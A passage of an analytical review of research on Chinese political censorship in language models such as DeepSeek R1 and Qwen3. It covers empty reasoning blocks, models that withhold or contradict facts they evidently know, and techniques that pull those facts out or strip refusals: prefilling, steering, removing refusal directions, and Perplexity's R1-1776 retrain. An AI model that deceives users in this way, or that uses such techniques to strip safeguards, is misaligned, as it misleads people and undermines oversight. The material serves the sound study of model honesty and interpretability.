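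R1 censors questions on nearly all of the 96 topics in the researchers' main test. DeepSeek may have needed only a small number of examples on a few subjects to produce this, because the model could have extended the pattern to the rest in the same way.

### How far the Taiwan result applies to R1

R1 differs from the test model in ways that could matter, so the experiment can't show how DeepSeek trained it.

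The test model may have been unusually easy to train in this direction. In Frank's study, the same Qwen model already favoured the Party's framing in Chinese, without DeepSeek's involvement. The Taiwan examples may therefore have partly brought out a tendency left by Alibaba's training. Naseh and colleagues chart the censorship rate for a version with no added examples, which helps to separate the effect of the examples from that of Alibaba's training, but repeating the experiment on a Llama model would be a cleaner test.

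The experiment also used far less other training material than DeepSeek did for R1. Thirty political examples made up 2.9% of the experiment's mixture. The same share of R1's 804,745 fine-tuning examples would be about 23,400, or 13% of the general ones. DeepSeek could have used very few political examples if their absolute number matters, but it would have needed thousands if their share matters. The experiment can't show which matters, because the researchers kept the reasoning set at 1,000 examples throughout.

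R1's general examples could also have limited the spread to other subjects. If DeepSeek's 178,000 general examples included many straightforward answers about history and politics, a few slogans about Taiwan might have had less influence. A set of reasoning problems doesn't teach the model to answer a question about Xinjiang plainly, because it contains almost nothing similar.

### Signs that DeepSeek's examples contained controls

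The best evidence is a typical refusal by the 70B Llama version, reported by Rager and colleagues, in which the reasoning block is empty and the answer begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." This is R1's stock refusal, which DeepSeek-V2.5 also used. A Llama model is very unlikely to have produced both the empty block and the sentence on its own, so the simplest explanation is that DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples included refusals in this form. Naseh and colleagues found very little censorship in the distilled models, but even they consider it plausible that the examples included some censored ones.

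If so, political controls were already present in R1's second fine-tuning stage, before DeepSeek used its reward models. Some may have carried over from V3's fine-tuning data.

The reward models' added effect is less certain. Perplexity's score of 80.53 for the 70B Llama version is close to the roughly 85% it found for R1 itself. If both figures come from the same prompts, which seems likely but isn't confirmed, a model that learned only from the examples was nearly as controlled as one that also went through the final RL stage. That would suggest that most of the control came from the examples. But Perplexity had a commercial interest in showing that the models needed retraining, and its broad definition of evasion may have raised both scores. Scoring the original Llama on the same prompts would show how much of the 80.53 came from DeepSeek's examples.

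## Suppressed reasoning and what it suggests about training

R1's stock refusal follows an empty reasoning block. R1 normally reasons before it answers, so it must have learned at some point in training to skip that step on political subjects. In other censored responses, the model discusses the subject in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer.

### Empty blocks as a sign of refusal

Rager and colleagues measured thought suppression in the 70B Llama version. They took a balanced set of 300 refusals and non-refusals from their search for forbidden subjects and checked how well an empty block predicts a refusal. Recall, the share of refusals that had an empty block, was 0.96. Precision, the share of responses with an empty block that were refusals, was 0.60. If the set contained 150 of each, the counts were roughly these:

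| | Empty reasoning block | Some reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 144 | 6 |
| No refusal | 96 | 54 |

The model rarely refused after reasoning, but it also skipped reasoning in most of the responses that weren't refusals. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the non-refusals without reasoning were harmless answers of three sentences or fewer, or longer answers that repeated the Party's position.

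The precision of 0.60 understates the link between empty blocks and political control, because template answers count as false alarms. Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where few responses are refusals. If one response in 100 were a refusal with an empty block, and ten of the other 99 also had empty blocks, precision would be about 0.09.

Naseh and colleagues defined their two types of censored response partly by the empty block, so the empty blocks they found for the full R1 are weak evidence of how often the model reasons first and censors afterwards.

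### What happens when the reasoning is cut off

To test whether an empty reasoning block causes refusals or merely accompanies them, Rager and colleagues assembled 100 harmless questions that the 70B model normally answers and closed the block before the model could write anything in it. The model refused three of the questions, including one about types of tea and their origins.

They conclude that thought suppression has "limited causal impact" on refusals, but they also write that it "causally influences refusal tendencies", even on harmless questions. The second claim rests on the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. The researchers compared the logits of "Sorry", a common first word in the model's refusals, and "Okay", a reference word, at the point where the answer begins. They did this for the same 100 questions with normal reasoning and with an empty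 block. With $z$ for a logit, they calculated

$$S = \frac{z_{\text{Sorry}}^{\text{empty}} - z_{\text{Okay}}^{\text{empty}}}{z_{\text{Sorry}}^{\text{normal}} - z_{\text{Okay}}^{\text{normal}}}.$$

$S$ is the gap between the two words after an empty block, divided by the same gap after normal reasoning. It was $3.43 \pm 1.21$, and the researchers interpret a value above one as a greater tendency to refuse.

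Both claims can be true. In the test that produced three refusals, the software always picked the most likely token, so a word could become much more likely without ever appearing. If the probability of "Sorry" rose from 0.001% to 0.1%, its logit would rise a lot, but the model would refuse no more often.

The bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't show the direction of the change. A gap of $d$ means that "Sorry" is $e^d$ times as likely as "Okay". A ratio of 3.43 shows only that the gap grew, and the gap can be positive or negative:

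| Gap after normal reasoning | Gap after an empty block | $S$ | How likely "Sorry" is, compared with "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3.43 | 3.43 | Rises from 2.7 times as likely to 31 times |
| −1 | −3.43 | 3.43 | Falls from 37% as likely to 3% |

On a question about tea, "Sorry" would probably score below "Okay". If it did so in both conditions, a ratio of 3.43 would mean that the empty block made "Sorry" even less likely relative to "Okay". The signs of the two gaps would show whether "Sorry" scored lower in both conditions.

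The choice of words also adds some doubt. R1 often begins its reasoning with "Okay", as Naseh and colleagues observed, so cutting off the reasoning could change that word's score for reasons unrelated to refusal. The stock refusal also begins with "I am sorry" rather than "Sorry". Rager and colleagues avoided the longer phrase because "I am" is common in many kinds of text.

The three refusals are therefore better evidence than the ratio, and they suggest a small effect. With 100 questions, the true refusal rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 9%.

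Reasoning matters much more on political questions than on others. In R1, most censored answers became full answers once the model reasoned. An empty reasoning block seems to have little effect by itself, but on subjects where the model has learned a slogan or a refusal, the model gives that response when the block is empty. Nobody seems to have tested intermediate cases, such as questions about massacres in other countries, with the block forced to be empty. If the model refused those too, the learned refusal would extend beyond Chinese politics.

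### When the answer leaves out the reasoning

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (June 2025) audited R1 for subjects that it discussed in its reasoning but not in its answer. The 646 topics come from China Digital Times, the archive that Naseh and colleagues also used, and each is linked to at least one article that the Chinese authorities suppressed. The researchers asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They also included 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage.

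Each response's score was the number of the topic's words in its answer divided by the number in its reasoning. A score of zero means the reasoning mentioned the topic by name but the answer did not.

| Result | Topics | Share of 646 |
|---|---|---|
| "Content Exists Risk" error | 4 | 0.6% |
| Blank reply | 8 | 1.2% |
| Topic words in the reasoning but not in the answer | 72 | 11.1% |
| At least one topic word in both | 562 | 87.0% |

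(The paper describes the 72 as 11.1% of the non-empty replies. They are 11.1% of all 646 topics and 11.4% of the 634 replies with text.)

Most of the 72 topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. They were more often specific events than general issues. The legal system, politics and history had the highest rates, while technology and the environment had no cases. Some of these groups are very small, with 19 topics on history and 15 on the environment.

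Counting words is a crude way to detect suppression. Suppose the topic is "Sarnovo strike shooting", an invented massacre. The template answer "Sarnovo enjoys lasting prosperity" would not count as suppression, because it contains the word "Sarnovo". "Soldiers fired on the dockworkers and killed forty" would count, even though it describes the shooting, because it uses none of the topic's three words. The count of 72 could therefore be too high or too low.

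None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero, but this is weak evidence that zero scores are specific to sensitive topics. If 11.4% of answers on any subject scored zero, there would still be about a 9% chance of finding none in 20 ($0.886^{20} \approx 0.09$). The full range of scores gives stronger evidence. Answers on the sensitive topics kept significantly fewer of the topic's words than answers on the comparison topics, both for events ($p = 0.001$) and for general issues ($p = 0.029$).

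To estimate what R1 would have written if it had followed its own reasoning, the researchers also gave that reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. For the events, the word "objective" appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's answer for 82 topics, "fact" for 58 and "transparency" for 52. For the general issues, R1's actual answers more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

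These lists are hard to interpret. The method assumes that R1 passes its reasoning to a separate base model that writes the answer, but R1 writes both as one continuous text. V3 received only the reasoning and was not told to answer the original question, so it may sometimes have reviewed the reasoning instead. That would explain why "review", "suggestion" and "improve" are among the words missing from R1's answers. A fairer test would be to give V3 an American model's reasoning on the same topics and see whether the same words are missing from that model's answers.

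A filter could also have produced some of the 72 cases. The audit used DeepSeek's API, and the researchers note that DeepSeek does not say whether it applies a filter between the reasoning and the answer. If software replaced an answer with a stock reply that changed the subject, the reply would contain none of the topic's words. A few of the distilled models' responses showed that the weights can produce this pattern without a filter, but apparently not often.

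In what may be the audit's most surprising result, which it barely discusses, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic in all 634 replies with text, so none of the reasoning blocks was empty. Yet R1 censored nearly all of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues gave it in Chinese. The audit mistakenly attributes the higher censorship rate in that study to distilled models with stricter moderation, when the rate came from R1 itself.

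The wording of the request is a more likely reason, since "please comment on this social issue" invites an essay. DeepSeek's API may also have used a chat format that makes R1 reason first. If so, it is hard to explain why R1 looked so heavily censored when DeepSeek's service was later compared with Amazon's, unless DeepSeek had changed the format or added other controls by then.

### Qwen3 and the duty to be positive

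Reasoning doesn't have the same effect on Qwen3. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on censored subjects with reasoning on and off, and found no significant difference in honesty. This result depends mainly on Qwen3-32B, because the other model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, kept writing its reasoning even when the researchers closed the reasoning block immediately. Alibaba had not trained that model to answer without reasoning.

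Qwen3's reasoning is itself slanted, so it may not improve the model's answers. In a test reported in China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), researchers asked a Qwen3 model, "What is China's international reputation?" and wrote the first line of its reasoning themselves. That line began with a need to remember "my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and ended with the start of a numbered list. The model filled in the list with rules to keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid any criticism. Its answer then listed achievements such as renewable energy and included nothing negative.

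For a question about China's human rights reputation, the list included rules to emphasise progress and to avoid direct references to Western countries or their standards. The researchers repeated the prompts and got the same lists.

The opening line is very leading. It tells the model that it has been fine-tuned on what to say about China and that it follows rules in every answer, so the model was almost certain to produce some kind of list. A model can write a plausible list of rules without having trained on one. For example, it could have learned from pretraining text how Chinese state media cover the country.

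But the leading line can't explain why the rules depend on the country. With the United States, Kenya or Belgium in place of China, the model wrote that its answers should be neutral and objective. On human rights, its rules for the other countries were to include both positives and negatives. Qwen3 evidently associates China with a different standard, though the test can't show whether that association came from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or pretraining. The test also doesn't show that Qwen3 writes such rules unprompted. Counting them in its ordinary reasoning about several countries would be a better test.

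A less artificial example, in which nobody had written the start of the answer, comes from a model that the Japanese company Abeja built on Qwen2.5. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* reports that, when asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model wrote that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". This is a single reply, and the statement was in the answer, not in a reasoning block.

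### Did the training examples lack reasoning?

*Test your interpretability techniques by de-censoring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the deceptive behaviour of Chinese models to "extensive SFT and RLHF" (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback) but doesn't test the effect of either. A more specific guess for R1, based on its empty reasoning blocks, is that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data paired political questions with an empty block and a fixed answer, and R1 learned to imitate both.

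The Taiwan experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows that this method works on a small model. That model also skipped its reasoning on some science questions but still answered them, so imitation can evidently transfer the empty reasoning block without the censorship.

Such examples could have entered R1's data simply through the fine-tuning data that DeepSeek reused from V3. V3 is an ordinary assistant that doesn't write a reasoning block, so any political answers in that data would have come without reasoning unless DeepSeek added some. The stock refusal that R1 shares with DeepSeek-V2.5 fits this explanation. DeepSeek may therefore never have decided to stop R1 from reasoning about politics.

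A habit of skipping reasoning before short answers would not explain why R1 skips it before political slogans. Such a habit would fit the empty reasoning blocks before short harmless answers, and it could explain a one-line refusal. But R1 almost always gives template answers instead of refusals, and these can run to a full paragraph, as its reply about Taiwan's independence movement did.

A stronger version of the objection is that R1 might have learned to skip its reasoning whenever it already has a fixed answer, whether to a greeting or to a question about Taiwan. It could then have learned the empty reasoning block from harmless examples and the slogans from somewhere else, including pretraining. The habit of skipping would still have come from examples without reasoning.

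Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stronger alternative explanation, because DeepSeek's safety reward model could have given higher scores to responses without reasoning. But the distilled models, which DeepSeek didn't train with RL, often skip reasoning on political questions too. They must have learned this from the fine-tuning examples, which R1 was also trained on before its last RL stage.

RL could still have made the habit much stronger in R1. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) tested R1, its 8B Llama version and four other models on 300 political prompts. An automated tool scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the subject of its prompt. R1 averaged 0.60, mainly because of its template answers about China, while the 8B version averaged 0.79, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

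That could be because RL turned an occasional habit into a regular one, or because the 8B version ran in a chat format that made it reason first. Chen doesn't report how many reasoning blocks were empty. To separate the two explanations, one could run R1 and all six distilled models on the same questions in the same format and count the empty blocks. If R1 skipped its reasoning far more often than the distilled models, RL would be a likely reason, though R1's larger size and different base model could also contribute.

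## What the models know and how they withhold it

A model that gives a false account of a massacre may never have learned what happened, or it may have learned the facts and also learned not to state them. The difference helps locate the controls. Missing facts suggest gaps in the pretraining text, while withheld facts suggest that something else shaped the model's answers, probably in post-training.

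Knowing, detecting and withholding are easy to confuse. In the invented Sarnovo case, a model knows about the shooting if it can describe the event correctly in at least some settings. It detects the subject if its internal activity differs between questions about Sarnovo and similar questions about other places. It withholds what it knows if it omits or denies the shooting when a user asks. A model can know about the shooting, detect the subject and still answer honestly. It can also detect a sensitive subject it knows almost nothing about.

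### How the 90 questions were chosen

The most thorough test of knowledge comes from Casademunt and colleagues. Earlier researchers usually trained a model to hide something and then tried to get it out. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one to act on the knowledge that its user is female while denying that it knew this. Hiding of that kind may be unusually easy to find, so Casademunt and colleagues used Chinese models as their developers released them. They worked mainly with Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. (They considered the 70B Llama version of R1 but dropped it, because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1 itself.)

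OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Xinjiang and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered all 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer 0 if false, 50 if a refusal and 100 if correct. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, subject to a limit per topic. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90.

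Scoring refusals as 50 affected which questions they kept. A question that Qwen3 refused five times would average 50, while one with three false answers and two correct ones would average 40 and be more likely to be kept. The set therefore includes many questions that Qwen3 sometimes gets right, and it can't show how often Qwen3 states falsehoods about China in general.

To get reference facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, split the answers into single claims and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check them. They kept the more than 1,500 claims that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers. For a question about Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, the facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired it. An error shared by the two American models could pass this check, but a model is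 unlikely to produce details this specific by chance.

### True and false answers from the same model

Each model answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash then identified refusals, rated the other answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and checked each reference fact.

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 42.8 | 17.2 | 94.0 |
| Reference facts mentioned in an average answer | 44.9% | 14.1% | 82.0% |
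| Answers that contradict at least one fact | 36.6% | 45.4% | 3.9% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 17.6% | 0% |

GPT-4.1-mini supplied the facts, so its score is best read as a ceiling.

Repeating the questions brought out more facts. Over its ten answers, Qwen3-32B stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. The reverse was true of 22%, and it never mentioned the other 9%. Most of the facts were therefore available from the larger model without any special technique. The 8B model stated only 26% of the facts more often than it contradicted them, which could mean stronger control or less knowledge.

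### Raising the honesty score

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers tried several kinds of intervention that did not supply the missing facts.

| Type of technique | Honesty, Qwen3-32B | Honesty, Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B answers that contradict a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 17.2 | 36.6% |
| A general instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 19.8 | 35.2% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty in unrelated subjects | 52.0 | 40.2 | 32.9% |
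| Starting the model's answer for it | 53.4 | 23.1 | 29.0% |
| Pushing internal activity towards truthfulness | 59.5 | 25.9 | 24.8% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 62.9 | 34.8 | 16.9% |
| Earlier examples of accurate answers | 66.1 | 25.8 | 20.7% |

The clearest evidence of hidden knowledge comes from the 8B model. Before fine-tuning on honesty in unrelated subjects, it stated 26% of the reference facts more often than it contradicted them over ten answers. After fine-tuning, that share rose to 73%. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about Falun Gong or Tiananmen, so the facts must already have been in the weights.

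No technique removed all the falsehoods. The fine-tuned 8B model still contradicted 20% of the facts more often than it stated them. Some of these contradictions may come from content controls that the fine-tuning did not remove, but the model may also have learned some false claims as facts.

It is less clear why the techniques work. Filling the conversation with unrelated chat also made Qwen3-32B more honest, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information rather than by encouraging honesty. Honesty fell when they fine-tuned on the same ordinary questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model. That result comes from only the ten tuning questions, but it is consistent with a DeepSeek model passing on some of its behavior through unrelated answers.

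The researchers also tested versions of the models with the internal signal for refusal removed. The 8B model's refusal rate fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but its average answer still mentioned only about a quarter of the facts. Most of what this model withheld evidently didn't depend on refusing.

The two strongest techniques that don't require retraining also worked on much larger models:

| Model | Honesty, no technique | Plain text outside the chat format | Earlier examples of accurate answers |
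|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 | 82.6 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 75.6 | 50.5 |

R1-0528 contradicted at least one fact in 38% of its ordinary answers but only 6% of its plain-text ones. Its low starting score is surprising, because the researchers had turned reasoning on and the original R1 nearly always gave a full answer once it reasoned. R1-0528 may have learned to reason toward official answers, or it may often have left the reasoning block empty.

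In the plain-text test, R1-0528 and MiniMax-M2.5 often went on to list other questions that a Chinese chatbot would avoid, along with typical evasive answers. Casademunt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models know which topics are censored in China. The models probably do know, but they could have learned this from news reports and research papers in their pretraining data.

### Judging their own answers

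If a model knows that an answer is false, it may be able to classify it as false. Casademunt and colleagues sorted the models' answers into truthful and untruthful ones, leaving out unclear cases, and measured how well different judges could tell them apart. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of untruthful answers flagged} + \text{share of truthful answers passed}}{2}.$$

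Guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, judging the answer as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked whether its own last answer contained errors | 75.3% | 34.4% |

Both Qwen models came fairly close to GPT-4.1-mini when they judged an answer as if another model had written it. The 8B model flagged 95.5% of its untruthful answers in this way. When the researchers asked it directly about errors in its own answer, it admitted them in only 20.5% of the untruthful cases, and in 51.6% of the truthful ones. (The rates for its truthful answers are uncertain, because they seem to come from only about 30 answers.)

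Classifying an answer is easier than supplying the facts, so this is weaker evidence of knowledge. A model could recognise a slogan about ethnic harmony as evasive without knowing what happened in Xinjiang. However, Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged only 8.3% of truthful answers, so it wasn't flagging every answer on a sensitive subject.

### What a linear probe can read

Researchers can also look for this information in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. With $h$ for the activations, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, the probe labels a question as political if

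$$w \cdot h + b > 0.$$

The researcher chooses $w$ and $b$ to fit a set of labelled questions. If the probe then labels new questions correctly, the activations contain information about the label. The probe is separate from the model, though, so its success doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers.

Frank trained probes on 24 questions about subjects sensitive to the Communist Party and 24 matched questions about other subjects. The probes separated the two groups perfectly in all nine open-weight models, at every layer tested. But probes did just as well at separating food from technology, and even at separating questions with randomly assigned labels. A probe can fit almost any division of 48 questions because it has far more weights to adjust than questions to fit. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 4,096 activations per layer.

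A harder test is to train the probe on five subjects and apply it to a sixth. In eight models, probes at the best layer correctly classified 94% to 100% of questions on the sixth subject, whereas probes trained on random labels scored about 50% on new questions. Probe accuracy had little relation to how the models behaved. It was 94.8% in GLM-4-9B, which mostly answered accurately in Chinese, and 99.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, which mostly gave the Party's account.

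These scores are somewhat inflated because Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. Averaged over the middle layers, accuracy was about 79% in GLM-4 and 83% in Microsoft's Phi. Some subjects also had only two test questions. And because the comparison questions were unrelated to the Party, the probe may partly have detected that a question was about China. Adding harmless questions about Chinese cooking or geography would show how much this matters.

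Frank treats 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B as a clear case of detection without control, because the model almost never refused to answer even though a probe could find political content in its activations. But the paper gives no score for official framing in Yi's answers, so the model may still have favoured the Party's account.

Casademunt and colleagues used probes for a different purpose, to separate truthful answers from untruthful ones. They trained the probes on pairs that contained the same statement and differed only in whether the instruction was to be accurate or inaccurate. The probes reached a balanced accuracy of 71% on Qwen3-32B's answers about China and 83% on the 8B model's, which the researchers interpret as further evidence that the models represent the truth.

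However, the same probes did poorly on a standard test of common misconceptions. The 8B model's probe ranked a random false answer as more deceptive than a random true one 53% of the time, and Qwen3-32B's did so 61% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Probes that barely separate ordinary falsehoods from true answers may be responding to something else in the political answers, such as their promotional tone.

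### What happens when a direction is removed

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers can change the activations and watch the answers. They usually do this along a direction, a list of numbers as long as the activations. Frank obtained a political direction by averaging the activations for the political questions and subtracting the average for the comparison questions. With $\hat v$ for this direction scaled to length one, the intervention is

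$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

The term $h \cdot \hat v$ measures how strongly the activations point in the political direction. After the change, that strength is

$$h' \cdot \hat v = (1 - \alpha)(h \cdot \hat v).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would remove the political component exactly, but Frank tested Qwen3-8B with values from 2 to 20. If the code follows the formula, a value of 2 reverses the component and a value of 8 makes it seven times as strong in the opposite direction, so the experiment does more than remove it.

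Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but it almost never gave the facts. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the Party. Frank compared this with removing a safety direction derived from harmful and harmless requests.

| Content of Qwen3-8B's answers | Political direction, 96 answers | Safety direction, 48 answers |
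|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic text that lost the subject | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal or evasion | 1% | 58% |
| Accurate or partly accurate | 1% | 13% |

(The paper gives 72% as the share of wrong events and dates, but that figure also includes the generic text.)

Frank concludes that in Qwen3-8B the political direction also carries facts about the events, so removing it destroys those facts. The overshoot could also explain the result, because pushing the model hard away from Chinese politics might well make it describe a famous violent event from somewhere else. Repeating the test with $\alpha$ set to 1 would help to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the direction affects more than the decision to refuse.

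The paper reports cleaner results for GLM-4, Phi and the 7B distilled version of R1, with these models answering correctly once the direction is removed, but its numbers are much less decisive. In a combined sample of 32 answers per condition, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from six to four. A difference of two answers could easily be chance. No answer described the wrong event.

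The control tests are most useful for Qwen3-8B, which refused 23.6% of 72 questions. Removing directions for sentiment or formality, or a random direction, changed that rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. The distilled R1 refused two of its 48 questions at the start, so it had almost no refusals to remove.

Even in Qwen3-8B, the effect depended on which questions defined the direction. A direction that Frank derived from Tiananmen questions removed nearly all refusals on Tiananmen, but he had also used half of the test questions to define the direction and choose its strength. A repeat with separate questions couldn't confirm the effect, because the model refused none of them even before the intervention. A direction derived from eight subjects lowered refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

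Frank also argues that each developer's training produces a different mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, the distilled R1, Phi and Yi, the political and safety directions were almost unrelated. In GLM-4 they nearly coincided in the early layers, though much less so when the political direction was defined using a broader set of questions. Qwen3-8B's political direction had almost no effect on GLM-4, whose refusals fell from five of 48 to four. This last result is limited evidence of different mechanisms, because separately trained models arrange their activations differently, and a direction from one would probably be meaningless in another even if both handled politics in the same way.

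*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a follow-up study, looks for the parts of a model that turn detection into refusal. In Qwen3-8B it identifies a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One head responds to the sensitive content, and later ones strengthen the tendency to refuse. The measured effects are small, and tests on other models show that changing such heads can leave the answers almost unchanged.

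### Steering the small R1 models

Cyberey and Evans make a second measurement using a more careful intervention. They remove the component along a direction, then add back a chosen amount, $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the signal is gone. Positive and negative values have opposite effects on the model.

They began with a direction for refusal in eight ordinary chat models. On one set of harmful requests, pushing against refusal lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average probability of refusing from 91% to 6%. Pushing towards refusal made it reject almost every harmless request. With $\lambda$ near zero, models refused about half the time. Refusal can therefore depend heavily on a single direction, but these tests did not use political requests.

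In the 7B distilled version of R1, Cyberey and Evans found a second direction that tracks whether the model is about to skip its reasoning. Political prompts scored higher along it on average than harmful or harmless ones, and steering the model in the opposite direction made it more likely to reason. In one example, the steered model explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including the government's role in suppressing discussion of it. They show that steering can recover withheld information, but only through examples, so the method's success rate on political questions is unknown.

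Steered answers are good evidence of what a model knows only when they contain specific facts that someone can check. In the Taiwan example, the model began with the one-China principle, acknowledged under moderate steering that the issue is complex, and called Taiwan an independent nation under stronger steering. This is a change of position on a disputed question, and strong enough steering might produce almost any position.

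### Which stage supplied what

These results are easiest to explain if pretraining supplied the facts and post-training trained the models to withhold them. The claim about pretraining is well supported, because Qwen3 and R1-0528 stated hundreds of specific facts that the techniques had not supplied, and a developer that wanted to control these subjects would have little reason to teach those facts in fine-tuning. Some facts may still be missing, especially about obscure events and in small models.

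The second part is harder to establish, because a model could learn two competing accounts in pretraining. If its training text contained both accounts of the Sarnovo strike, it might sometimes answer truthfully and sometimes falsely without any training to hide the shooting. Casademunt and colleagues treat the mixture of true and false answers as a sign of suppressed knowledge, but the mixture would look much the same if the model had only learned both accounts. A text that mentions censorship could also bring out the foreign account because that account often appears alongside mentions of censorship.

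That explanation fits R1-0528 poorly, because its answers in Chinese differ so much from those of the original R1, which has the same base model. There is no such comparison for Qwen3. A useful test would put the 90 questions to a Qwen base model and its chat version, both as plain text with no mention of censorship, and then to the chat version in its normal format. If the base model gave the official account as often as the chat model does, pretraining would explain most of the falsehoods. If both versions gave the facts in plain text and the chat version gave the official account only in its normal format, post-training would be the likely source.

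The probe results are much weaker evidence of which training stage introduced the controls. Any model that can distinguish one subject from another will have activations that a probe can separate, whether or not the developer trained it to withhold anything. Phi scored 99% on the new-subject test, although Microsoft had no obvious reason to build in Chinese political controls. Frank did find that the political direction was more consistent across different samples of questions in Qwen models than in GLM-4 or Phi. Training Qwen to treat these subjects as a group could explain this, but so could differences in pretraining. Only a comparison with Qwen's base models could separate the two explanations.

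## Removing the controls by fine-tuning: R1-1776 and similar retrains

If R1 learned facts that its answers leave out, further training might get it to state them. Two American companies tried this soon after DeepSeek released R1. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, published R1-1776 on 18 February 2025, and Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1 in April. In the versions their makers tested, both models answer almost every political question that R1 avoided. But a smaller model that Perplexity retrained for the same purpose gave R1's stock refusal again when researchers ran it at lower numerical precision.

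### How Perplexity made R1-1776

Perplexity started with about 300 topics that human experts had identified as subject to Communist Party censorship. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's account of the next steps. Perplexity built a classifier to detect these topics in several languages and used it to search its users' prompts. It kept prompts that the classifier flagged with high confidence and that users had agreed to let it train on, then removed any containing personal information. That left 40,000 prompts.

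The classifier judged prompts by their subject, without considering R1's responses. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the 40,000 prompts as having triggered censored responses, but Perplexity doesn't claim this in its own account. R1 may already have answered some of them properly.

Each prompt also needed a factual answer, with reasoning in R1's usual style. According to The Decoder, Perplexity found this one of the hardest parts of the work, and it hasn't disclosed where the answers and reasoning came from. Not knowing their source limits what R1-1776 can show about R1. If people or another company's model wrote the answers, R1-1776 may have learned facts from them that R1 lacked. If R1 wrote them after someone got it to reason, the retraining mainly taught it to give consistently the kind of answers it could already give sometimes.

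The reasoning may have mattered as much as the facts, because R1 usually skips it on political subjects.

Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on these examples with Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 software, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* (2025). The 40,000 examples are about 5% of the number DeepSeek used in R1's second fine-tuning stage.

eWeek describes how one answer changed. On a question about Taiwan and Nvidia's share price, R1 made no financial prediction and restated China's claim to the island. R1-1776 gave a financial analysis and mentioned that China might retaliate against American companies with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

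### Perplexity's own results

Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether each answer was evasive or "overly sanitized". *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives the company's figures:

| Model | Answers that the judges rated as censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 85% |
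| DeepSeek-V3 | About 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 5% |
| o3-mini | About 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1-1776 | 0% |

A score of zero on 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the result is strong within the scope of the test. But Perplexity chose the prompts and the judges, and it had a product to promote. Perplexity doesn't say whether the test included topics outside the 300 it had trained on. If it didn't, the test shows that R1-1776 learned what Perplexity taught it, but not how it would handle a banned protest outside those topics.

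The judges also looked for evasion but didn't check for factual errors. If soldiers had killed 40 dockworkers in the invented Sarnovo strike and a model answered that they had killed 4,000, the judges would count that answer as uncensored.

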